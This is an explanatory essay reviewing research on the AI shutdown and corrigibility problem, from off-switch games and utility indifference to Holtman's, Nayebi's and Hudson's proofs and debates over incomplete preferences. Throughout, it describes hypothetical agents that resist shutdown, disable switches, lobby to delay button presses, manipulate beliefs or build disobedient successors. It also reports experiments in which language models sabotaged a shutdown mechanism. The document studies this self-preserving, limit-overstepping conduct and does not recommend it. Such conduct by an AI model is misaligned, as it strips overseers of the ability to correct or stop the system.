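Partly improving the human's information or the robot's ability to communicate can make the robot wait for the human less often. In a variant with three versions, the robot always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, it runs one type of code without asking, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one message to those the robot can send makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

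These robots bypass the human because doing so gives her a better result on average, so this may not be a failure. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. Someone might want to keep the final say even if it lowers the average, and a robot that maximises the payoff ignores this unless the designers included it.

### When nothing is left to learn

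Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* (about 2017) starts from the idea that people could persuade an uncertain AI to accept shutdown by telling it that they know something about its goal that it doesn't, and that they can pursue the goal better without it. If the AI could only guess or defer to them, it might agree.

But the AI can instead stay on, learn its goal by watching people, and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

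Suppose the robot in the first numerical example can also disable its switch and then study the human to find out whether the action is good, which lowers the payoff by 0.5. This option is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Waiting for a human who errs one time in ten is worth 5, so the robot disables the switch, even though her error rate is well below the earlier threshold of 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. They called it an important limitation that the human's decision was their robot's only source.

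If the robot learns correctly, the human gets 5.5 instead of 5 and has little reason to object. Yudkowsky is worried about a robot whose method of inferring human wishes is flawed, so that it ends up with the wrong goal after seeing all the evidence.

Making the goal harder to learn would not solve this. The robot defers because it thinks human behaviour reflects the goal, so it can learn the goal from that behaviour. If behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the robot has no reason to defer. And if it can't resolve some of its uncertainty, it will eventually stop looking for evidence and act on the average of the remaining possibilities as if it were a fixed goal.

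### Is the model at fault, or the framework?

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander published their exchange that year in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it asks people, and once they answer "red" it has no more use for them.

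Russell replied that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips. An AI that starts by considering a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Everyone already agreed that an AI with a fixed goal resists shutdown, so in his view the example shows nothing new about assistance games.

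On this defence, a robot with a correct model should act when it is sure enough. A robot that is rightly 95 per cent confident gains 9 on average by acting, whereas waiting for someone who errs one time in ten gains 8.5. If a robot is confident and wrong, its model is at fault and the designers should fix it. Russell added that if the learned goal is slightly off, so that people get 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

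Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop asking; it stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering. A perfect rule for learning human wishes would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but if the rule contained a mistake, the AI would not let anybody correct the mistake.

Carey had made a similar point in 2017. A shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it should work even if the designers got the robot's beliefs, reward formula or list of actions wrong. Carey wanted a small module that could override the rest of the system and was simple enough to verify, and he wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a robot as an assistance game, so he was not rejecting the framework.

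The rejoinder is stronger than the defence. Russell's slightly mistaken AI is harmless because he measured the mistake by how much value people lose. A small mistake in the code can lose much more, as when one wrong sign makes an option worth −50 look worth 54. A broader range of starting possibilities would help if it included the truth, but Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real systems will use approximations that may leave the truth out. Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim, without proving it in the exchange, that any rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Russell disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

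This is partly a factual question about future systems, which the games can't settle. The mathematics is much less controversial. Neither Carey nor Yudkowsky claims that the original theorem is false, and Russell doesn't dispute that a robot with a sufficiently bad model will resist. Researchers have mostly worked out which assumptions the result needs. For example, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL agent never keeps running when a vigilant human would tell it to stop. The agent has to know what the human observes, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

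The remaining disagreement is about what the proposal was supposed to guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed that the right amount of uncertainty gives a robot an incentive to accept oversight and leads to safer designs. A co-author of the 2022 post wrote that, as far as he knew, they never believed it would keep a robot correctable under the faults that Carey introduced. Carey's example doesn't refute the theorem's explanation of why a well-designed assistant would listen to people. But anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to expect that people could switch off a badly designed assistant is claiming more than it proves.

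### Rules that don't depend on the robot's estimate

Work from 2025 mostly supports the critics on this point. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The first reason is newer. Free information can't hurt an agent that maximises expected value, but an agent that decides in some other way might turn it down.

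*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explicitly models how the robot learns what the human wants. The human sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and the robot uses a standard machine-learning model to estimate her preferences. The paper confirms that the robot never bypasses a fully rational human. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot defers only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty, so a system that produces a single best guess about what people want does not defer. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, since the robot in the first example is uncertain and still acts when *e* is above 0.4.

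Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extended their argument in December in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). They point out that developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick differently on different days. The robot then overestimates how often she makes mistakes, which gives it more reason to ignore her.

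They also propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. Nayebi also ranks safety above the task in the proof for the off-switch game in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). In the original proposal, obedience was supposed to follow from the robot's uncertainty about what people want. A priority rule instead makes obedience a separate requirement, which is closer to what Carey asked for.

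Developers would still have to get a real system to follow such a rule. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models in those experiments resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to put before a user's requests.

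## Was corrigibility shown to be impossible, and have later proofs escaped the result?

Carey wanted a robot to accept shutdown even if its designers had made mistakes elsewhere. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, had set out what this would require. They examined ways of building such an agent, proved that these didn't meet the requirements, and concluded that the problem was still unsolved. Their proof covers particular designs, so it doesn't show that corrigibility is impossible. Koen Holtman, Aran Nayebi and Rubi Hudson have since published proofs for designs that they say succeed.

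### Five requirements and a design that fails one

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates the five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey shutdown orders too.
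5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Requirements 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. An agent that expects less utility from shutting down than from continuing has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects more, it has a reason to press the button itself. The 2015 paper discusses a proposal called utility indifference, which builds on earlier work by Armstrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes it as giving the agent the same utility for shutting down as the agent believes it would get by continuing.

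A correction term makes the agent expect the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Let N be the score the agent expects from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and S the score it expects from shutting down. After a press, the agent gets its shutdown score plus N − S. If N is 100 and S is 5, the correction is 95, and the agent expects 100 either way.

Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show why the balance has to be exact. The agent running the factory can build ten cars per time step, earning 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on a petrol car earns −2. The press therefore cuts the agent's earnings from 20 points a step to 10. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. It loses 2 points by doing this,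 but gains 10 from one extra step of petrol production. In the simulations, the agent lobbied whenever it had any lobbying power. When each lobbying action delayed the press by two steps, nobody pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life.

Holtman then changed how many points the agent earns for an electric car after the press. The agent still lobbied for a delay at 1.5 points, but lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. At 2 points, it earned 20 points per step both before and after the press, and it stopped lobbying. Designers can't always set this figure beforehand, because people may choose the new reward only when they press the button, and the agent can then lobby over that choice too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the correction itself at the moment of the press.

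According to Holtman, the 2015 paper proves that the designs it considers fail requirement 4. Indifference causes trouble here because an agent that expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button gains nothing by building successors that respond to it. If an obedient successor takes slightly more resources to build than a disobedient one, the agent builds the disobedient one.

Hudson mentions another known fault, which is that the correction depends on the agent's beliefs, so the agent has an incentive to manipulate them before a shutdown. In the numerical example, an agent that made itself expect 1,000 points from continuing would get 1,000 points for shutting down.

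These are real failures, but a design that treats successors or beliefs differently might avoid them. Holtman later complained that the paper had somehow started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard.

### Turner's argument about a whole class of agents

An argument by the alignment researcher Alex Turner comes closer to a general impossibility result. He calls an agent strictly corrigible if all its optimal plans leave people able to correct it, and weakly corrigible if at least one does.

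Suppose an agent can reach any of ten outcomes if it disables correction, but people will steer it to one particular outcome if it leaves correction on. The agent's reward depends only on the outcome. Disabling correction never reduces the reward it can get, because it can still reach the outcome people would have chosen, so it can't be strictly corrigible. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, without ties, there is a nine in ten chance that it prefers one of the others, in which case it isn't even weakly corrigible. This chance rises with the number of outcomes.

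Designers could give the agent extra reward for outcomes it reaches with correction left enabled. But the agent may then gain by manipulating people into correcting it when they otherwise wouldn't. Rewarding only the right corrections would avoid this, but designers want a corrigible agent because they don't know in advance which corrections will be right.

Turner's argument covers far more agents than the 2015 proof, but it assumes that reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, and a designer can drop that condition. He suggests a partial remedy that does so, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with if it had done nothing. Disabling correction changes that ability a lot, so the agent has a reason not to do it. His example did not include manipulation.

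Utility indifference makes an agent only weakly corrigible. Leaving the button alone is one of its optimal plans, but so is disabling the button if that doesn't reduce its utility. The balanced agent in Holtman's factory stops lobbying because lobbying would mean building one fewer car.

### Holtman's safety layer

In a paper first published in 2019, Holtman claims to show how to add a safety layer to any utility-maximising agent, however capable. He proves that the resulting agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth of his own.

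The safety layer is a change to the agent's utility function. When somebody presses the button, the agent switches to its new reward and receives a balancing term that makes up the difference from what it would otherwise have received. The balancing term reuses Armstrong's idea. Holtman adds a detailed analysis of agents that can reason about protecting their utility functions and about building other agents, which is where the 2015 designs failed. Holtman's agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the safety layer, just as most agents have an incentive to protect their goals.

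Holtman's model allows for nearly anything the agent might build, because the agent's possible actions include every command it could send to any device or sub-agent that might ever exist. People and their institutions follow the same physics as everything else in the model, so the proofs don't rely on the agent treating them specially. But the agent in the proofs never makes certain prediction mistakes that a learning agent can make, and Holtman acknowledges that such mistakes can make the layer less effective.

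The proofs also apply only in what Holtman calls non-hostile universes. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features, for example through a successful attack. Ideally, an agent with a damaged safety layer would become only a little less safe, but Holtman lists this as an unsolved problem. The condition is fair, since no design can guarantee how an agent will behave after somebody has rewritten it. But the proofs therefore don't cover a sabotaged agent, which people would particularly want to be able to switch off.

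### An argument about an abstract

In 2021 Holtman posted an overview of the many meanings people had given to "corrigibility" and linked to his paper as an example of a design that provably meets more of the 2015 requirements. Yudkowsky commented that he hadn't looked at the paper yet but would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract. He advised readers not to take such large claims at face value. Holtman was puzzled because he didn't think the claims were large.

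Turner agreed with Yudkowsky about the abstract. He had spent half an hour reading about six pages and writing his comment. He thought Holtman was writing "an agent is corrigible" when he meant that it satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner writes "POWER" for the quantity he has defined and "power" for the ordinary idea, so that readers don't mistake a theorem about POWER for one about power.

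Turner understood corrigibility, in its ordinary sense, as a way of thinking in which an agent recognises that its motives might be flawed in ways it can't fix, and defers to people for that reason. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested formalising something like humility or philosophical uncertainty. Turner didn't know how to begin defining such a property, so he would have been surprised if one paper had both defined it and proved that an agent has it.

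Holtman accepted that he had proved only the formal properties. He said this was normal in mathematical writing, and that in 2019 he had assumed people in the field would take "corrigibility" to mean the list in the 2015 paper. Later that year he found that its meaning was "all over the place", and he has since tried to avoid the word in his technical papers. He had deliberately used indifference because he didn't know how to formalise humility either.

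They also disagreed about how strong the guarantee was meant to be. Turner pointed to the claim that the layer works for arbitrarily advanced agents. If that were true, he said, he could apply it to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and be sure it would never stop people from switching it off, which would be an absolute breakthrough. Holtman answered that he was offering a way to reduce risk, with some risk left over. He thought his critics expected mathematics to deliver perfect safety under all circumstances, which nobody can provide. Turner then reworded the abstract to say that the layer "significantly increases the probability" that an agent won't resist, and Holtman said this was what he had meant.

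In his most technical objection, Turner asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button could tell whether people are pressing it or a rock has fallen on it. Holtman replied that the agent doesn't have to, because any press stops it, whatever the cause. He didn't trust a machine-learning system to distinguish people from rocks in every emergency, and he preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop.

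This answers the question about the rock. Turner argued more broadly that researchers don't know how to reliably pick out particular things in an AI's model of the world, and that this is harder if the AI is a messy learned system. Holtman said that people already do this routinely for simple signals such as stop buttons. For more advanced systems, he recommended testing them thoroughly and then keeping them in the conditions they were tested in, for instance by confining a paperclip-making AI to its factory. Turner doubted that people would survive the testing. A proof that starts from the model's assumptions can't settle his objection, which is about whether those assumptions would hold for a real system.

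Neither critic identified an error in the proofs, and neither had read them. Most of the exchange was about what the abstract led readers to expect and who decides what "corrigible" means. Turner had the better case about the abstract, which claims more than Holtman said he meant, but that doesn't make the theorem false. The criticisms that bear on the mathematics are that it assumes the agent makes no prediction errors of certain kinds and that it counts any signal from the button as a press. Holtman stated both assumptions openly, so they limit where the theorem applies but don't refute it.

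In the same discussion, Holtman and Yudkowsky briefly disagreed about who coined the word "corrigibility". Holtman had written that Robert Miles did, while Yudkowsky remembered coining it himself. Somebody found a May 2014 comment in which Miles suggested the word. Yudkowsky then agreed that Miles had named the concept but hadn't invented it, and Holtman changed his post to say so.

### Nayebi's five ranked rewards

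Nayebi claims to have found the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with its own impossibility result. The result covers environments where the agent earns nothing after shutting down, some disasters earn a positive reward, and the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. If the agent simply maximises its total discounted reward, no single reward function meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every such environment.

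This result covers a whole class of designs, unlike the 2015 result. But it follows mostly from its conditions, since an agent that gets nothing for shutting down and something for continuing will prefer to continue. Utility indifference rewards the agent for shutting down, so the result doesn't cover it.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate rewards:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
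| Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals, adapted from Turner's attainable utility preservation |
| Task | How useful the result is to the human |

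The agent adds the rewards together, with weights chosen to put safety first. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights, in the order of the table, are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting instead of acting gains the agent 20 points for deference. Acting instead of waiting could gain it at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task. It could gain nothing for switch access, because waiting leaves the switch working. The most the agent could gain by acting is therefore 19 points, which is less than 20, so it always waits.

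The single-round theorem generalises this argument to hold whatever the human and the agent each know, and however often the human makes mistakes. Unlike some of the robots that Garber and colleagues studied, Nayebi's agent doesn't stop waiting when the human learns more, because it earns points for waiting. Another theorem allows for errors in the learned rewards and in the agent's planning, and shows that the chance of a safety failure in a single round is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

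This is a sound way to get obedience in one round, but it works by rewarding the agent directly for obeying. The agent also has to ask before every action, so a household robot would need permission to pick up each mug. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements and still leave the human worse off on average, or violate them and benefit her. To ensure a benefit, the human must switch the agent off whenever she expects its action to do worse than shutdown, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average.

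The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents for which a reward two rounds away counts less than 1/81 as much as one now. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor, or how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. One of those margins is always smaller than the weight on low impact. *M* is always more than four times that weight, because it includes all four safety weights and low impact has the smallest. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ must be less than 1/9. The first version of *Core Safety Values*, from July 2025, suggested enlarging the gaps between the weights for agents that care more about the future, but the limit on γ holds for any choice of weights.

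Even for such short-sighted agents, the guarantees are loose. The bound on the chance of a safety failure multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. For ten rounds with γ below 1/9, that factor is more than 435 million. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For ten rounds, the chance that this loss exceeds 0.9 is at most 96 per cent, provided no other safety failure occurs.

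The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is weaker still. It holds only if the errors are below a limit that depends on *g* − *B*, where *B* is the largest possible task reward in a round and *g* is the agent's lowest average task reward in any round without a safety failure. Under these definitions, *g* can't exceed *B*, so the limit is at most zero. The theorem therefore guarantees a benefit only for an agent that makes no errors and always gets the maximum task reward.

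The paper meets requirement 4, which the 2015 designs did not, by stipulating that any agent the original creates inherits all five rewards. Nayebi recognises that an attacker might change these rewards, and proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. An auditor can, however, efficiently check whether the agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

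The wording of the main claim changed between versions. In July 2025, Nayebi called the work the "first implementable framework for corrigibility", listed ways to measure each reward in existing language models, and said that only the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the rewards accurately remained. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi instead claims the first complete formal solution, limits this claim to the off-switch game, and says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. This describes more accurately where the result applies, but "complete" still seems too strong because the theorem for many rounds guarantees little and assumes obedient successors.

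### Hudson's free refusal

Hudson's method, published in October 2025, starts by letting the agent refuse to be changed. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, and a human will tell it to stop if she can. It can unplug its off switch first and lose 1 point, or leave the switch alone and ignore her. Ignoring her is better because it keeps all 10 points. If designers force the agent to obey, it unplugs the switch and gets 9, much as Carey's robot avoided its switch.

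Hudson avoids this by scoring each action according to what the agent expects to earn if it refuses all changes to its goal, including shutdown. The agent then gets a small bonus for accepting changes after all. With a bonus of half a point, the scores are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, ignore the human | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, obey the human | 0 | 10.5 |
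| Unplug the switch, ignore the human | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, obey the human | 9 | 9.5 |

Because the calculation doesn't penalize refusing, unplugging the switch wastes a point. The bonus then makes obeying slightly better than refusing, which Turner would say breaks the tie that indifference leaves.

The agent maximises only its immediate score, but the agent can still plan ahead because the score is a forecast of long-term results. Designers can also avoid utility indifference's problem with beliefs by awarding the score after the agent chooses an action but before it acts. Any change it then makes to its beliefs comes too late to raise the score. The bonus works even if the forecast is inaccurate, because the same forecast applies whether or not the agent obeys.

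Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until somebody requests a change, the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal. The performance claim assumes that the rest of the world reacts the same way whichever goal the agent has. The theorem also excludes goals that include avoiding change for its own sake.

The result depends heavily on how Hudson defines corrigibility. A goal counts as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were certain not to change. This rules out actions the agent takes to avoid being changed, but not actions that prevent a change as a side effect. Suppose the agent could reuse parts of the switch for a gain of 2 points. Unplugging the switch would then be worth 11 points, or 11.5 with the bonus, and the agent would do it. The goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because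 the agent would have taken the parts anyway. Carey had found the same weakness in 2017 in a robot that received equal reward for shutting down. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking changes when it loses nothing by doing so, and says that developers should make sure the agent does lose something by interfering.

Hudson handles requirement 4 by letting the agent refuse changes on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent those create in turn. The agent also receives a penalty for creating one that isn't corrigible. This assumes developers know which actions create such agents. Hudson describes this part as more stylised and says it needs further research on where one agent ends and another begins.

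Two small experiments support the basic method. In one, an agent moved across a grid towards a goal and could disable tiles that might shut it down. It was supposed to disable only the tiles that gave illegitimate orders. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did, and neither did agents rewarded for being shut down or hard-coded to accept it. In the other, agents picked fruit and could be ordered to stop picking unripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting the order also worked well. Hudson calls these results preliminary and has not tested the method on language models.

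### Whether the later proofs solve the 2015 problem

Hudson writes that there had been little progress on useful corrigible goals since 2015, and Nayebi writes that earlier proposals only partially met the five requirements. In 2019, Holtman had claimed to meet all five, but neither cites him. None of the three proofs contradicts the 2015 result, because each changes the design that failed. All three meet requirement 4 on paper, but Nayebi and Hudson do so by assuming much of what an engineer would have to build.

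According to Holtman's overview, the 2015 paper presented its list of requirements as a first set of tests and acknowledged that an agent might pass them all without being fully corrigible. In the second version of his paper, Holtman reports that one of his later papers describes an agent that provably meets every requirement on the 2015 list, and his own sixth, but is still less corrigible than people would want.

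## Do coherence arguments break agents with incomplete preferences?

Holtman, Nayebi and Hudson all leave the agent with a complete ranking of outcomes and adjust the scores so that it accepts shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing part of the ranking instead. His agent would care how well it does its job but would have no preference about when it shuts down. Its preferences would be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, it would neither prefer one to the other nor treat them as equally good.

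The main objection comes from coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose preferences don't fit a single scale of value will sometimes foreseeably end up worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would presumably avoid this, so critics expect it to complete its preferences. Thornley's proposal would then fail for the agents that people might most need to switch off.

### Three theorems about a shutdown button

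In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) keeps four of the five requirements from the 2015 corrigibility paper, dropping the one about building other agents. He proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. They cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 proofs, which roughly concern agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by probability).

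Suppose a shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The agent's choice affects nothing else. Thornley proves that an agent that would rather keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that would rather shut down will reliably try to cause it.

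The proof has six conditions. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and it wants a higher chance of whatever it prefers. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. It doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes it finds equally good. It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, apart from the results of trying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that many agents would probably favour preventing shutdown under these conditions.

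This matters more because Thornley's next theorem suggests that useful agents with complete preferences will often care about the button. If such an agent is indifferent between two options and prefers a third to one of them, it also prefers the third to the other. In his example, an agent can follow a short or a long trajectory (a course of events up to shutdown) and discover between zero and five facts on either. Among trajectories of equal length, it prefers those with more facts.

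If this agent is indifferent between three facts on a short trajectory and two on a long one, it must prefer four on a short one to two on a long one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long one, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

Thornley also proves that a patient agent will sacrifice some of what it values to control when it shuts down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and that a period without discoveries is worth no more to it than being off. It can discover 50 facts in the first period and then shut down, or spend that period keeping people away from the button and discover 101 facts in the second. It prefers to delay shutdown, even though this means giving up the 50 facts. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent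 with no patience would be nearly useless.

To be sure that an agent won't interfere, designers have to make it violate one of the conditions. Thornley considers training it to dislike interfering, but it might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. It could later hide its behaviour, build a decoy button or get another agent to help. The dislike might also be too weak to stop it when an unusually good opportunity arises. He finds no condition that designers could clearly train an agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help, but he says he is exploring completeness as a candidate.

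### A gap instead of a tie

Someone who has no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option shows which. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap.

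The fact-finder could have gaps in all 36 pairs and still prefer five facts to four on trajectories of equal length. Gaps have an advantage over utility indifference, which needs an exact balance, because a gap remains if one option gets slightly better.

A gap in the agent's preferences doesn't by itself keep the agent away from the button, since an agent with no preference might interfere at random. Thornley therefore adds further requirements. One of them, as Sami Petersen describes it in a discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), is roughly that the agent must not mind shifting probability between trajectories with different shutdown times. If disabling the button takes as long as discovering one fact, an agent that disables it will have one fact fewer at any given shutdown time. An agent that compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time therefore has a reason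 to leave the button alone.

### From A to A−

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple example of how an agent with a gap in its preferences can end up worse off. The agent prefers A to a slightly worse option, A−, but can't rank either against B. For the fact-finder, A could be five facts on a long trajectory, A− four facts on a long one, and B three facts on a short one. The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.

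1. The agent has A, and somebody offers to swap it for B. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. Somebody then offers to swap B for A−. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.
3. It now has A−, although it prefers A and could have kept it.

An agent with complete, transitive preferences can't lose by trading A for B and then B for A−. If it ranks B below A, it refuses the first trade. Otherwise it ranks B at least as high as A, and therefore above A−, so it refuses the second.

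Thornley replied to this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post from February 2023. The agent's preferences allow it to make both trades but don't force it to. It can adopt the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse A− after trading A for B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

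The rule could cause trouble if it left the agent with only options worse than one it had turned down. Thornley argues that this won't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would foresee the problem and keep the better option. An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming may still end up worse off, but this could be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

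The post also challenges the claim that theorems show that capable agents must maximise expected utility. The most commonly cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness. It doesn't show that an agent that violates these conditions will lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern choices that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some readers objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too strictly, but that objection is more about the post's title than about the trades.

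Thornley's rule prevents the loss in Chang's example, but it doesn't stop an agent from refusing trades that would have benefited it.

### Wentworth changes his mind

John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He described an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, so it never swaps one for the other. He modelled the agent as a committee in which every member has a veto, and wrote that such an agent need not be exploitable or choose a course that is worse by its own standards.

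A commenter asked whether one member of the committee could veto any plan that stops people from using an off switch. Wentworth answered that this member would have to be a utility maximiser that doesn't want to block the switch, and designers would still have to work out how to specify one.

In June 2023, Wentworth withdrew the claim about incomplete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, opens by quoting the 2019 passage, and Wentworth then says that Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, convinced him the claim was wrong. He and Soares had discussed it more than a year earlier, but Wentworth wrote it up only after Thornley entered a research contest with a proposal to solve the shutdown problem using incomplete preferences.

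The new argument also uses pizza. Wentworth and Lorell have to choose one together, and they value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to Lorell | Value to Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, somebody offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, somebody offers them pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the swap to anchovy and Lorell vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they always keep what they have. Lorell gets 2 on average and Wentworth gets 1.5.

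If both agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Lorell's average rises to 2.5 and Wentworth's to 2. The agreement amounts to ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which fills the gaps in their joint preferences.

If they started with anchovy 75 per cent of the time, Lorell would lose by giving up his veto completely, because his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. But he could agree to give it up with a probability of one-third. Both would then gain, because they would still end up with anchovy 75 per cent of the time, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25 per cent.

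Wentworth and Lorell argue that this kind of agreement is available whenever someone prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. The same applies to a single agent, which can commit itself in advance or change its own preferences. Thornley's fact-finder fits this description, since it prefers five facts to four on a long trajectory but can't rank three facts on a short one against either. If an agent has no such trio of options, its preferences already amount to a utility function. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to become a utility maximiser.

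Thornley's rule doesn't help here because the pizza buyers never accept anything worse than an option they turned down. They miss out on a gain that they can see only by considering both possible starting pizzas together.

The post presents the argument as informal and lists several weaknesses. For example, the buyers in the original version ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement. Their beliefs about which offers are coming might also differ too much for them to agree on the odds.

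Copies of the 2019 post from November 2024 and May 2025 have no correction notice in the text. The November 2024 copy links to the later post, but only in an automatic list of dozens of posts and comments that cite the 2019 post. In February 2026, someone commented on the 2019 post with a link to the later one.

### Petersen's reply

In an August 2023 post, Petersen rejects the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent choose a course worse by its own standards. He proposes a rule called dynamic strong maximality. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. As it carries out its plan, it avoids options worse than something it could have chosen earlier.

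In the pizza example, the rule requires a single agent with the same preferences to plan before it knows which pizza it will start with. The agent rejects the plan of always keeping its pizza because always swapping is better. It gets the benefit of the agreement without changing its preferences. Petersen proves that agents following his rule neither accept sure losses nor miss sure gains in a wide range of cases, including many with uncertain outcomes. His proofs don't require transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference.

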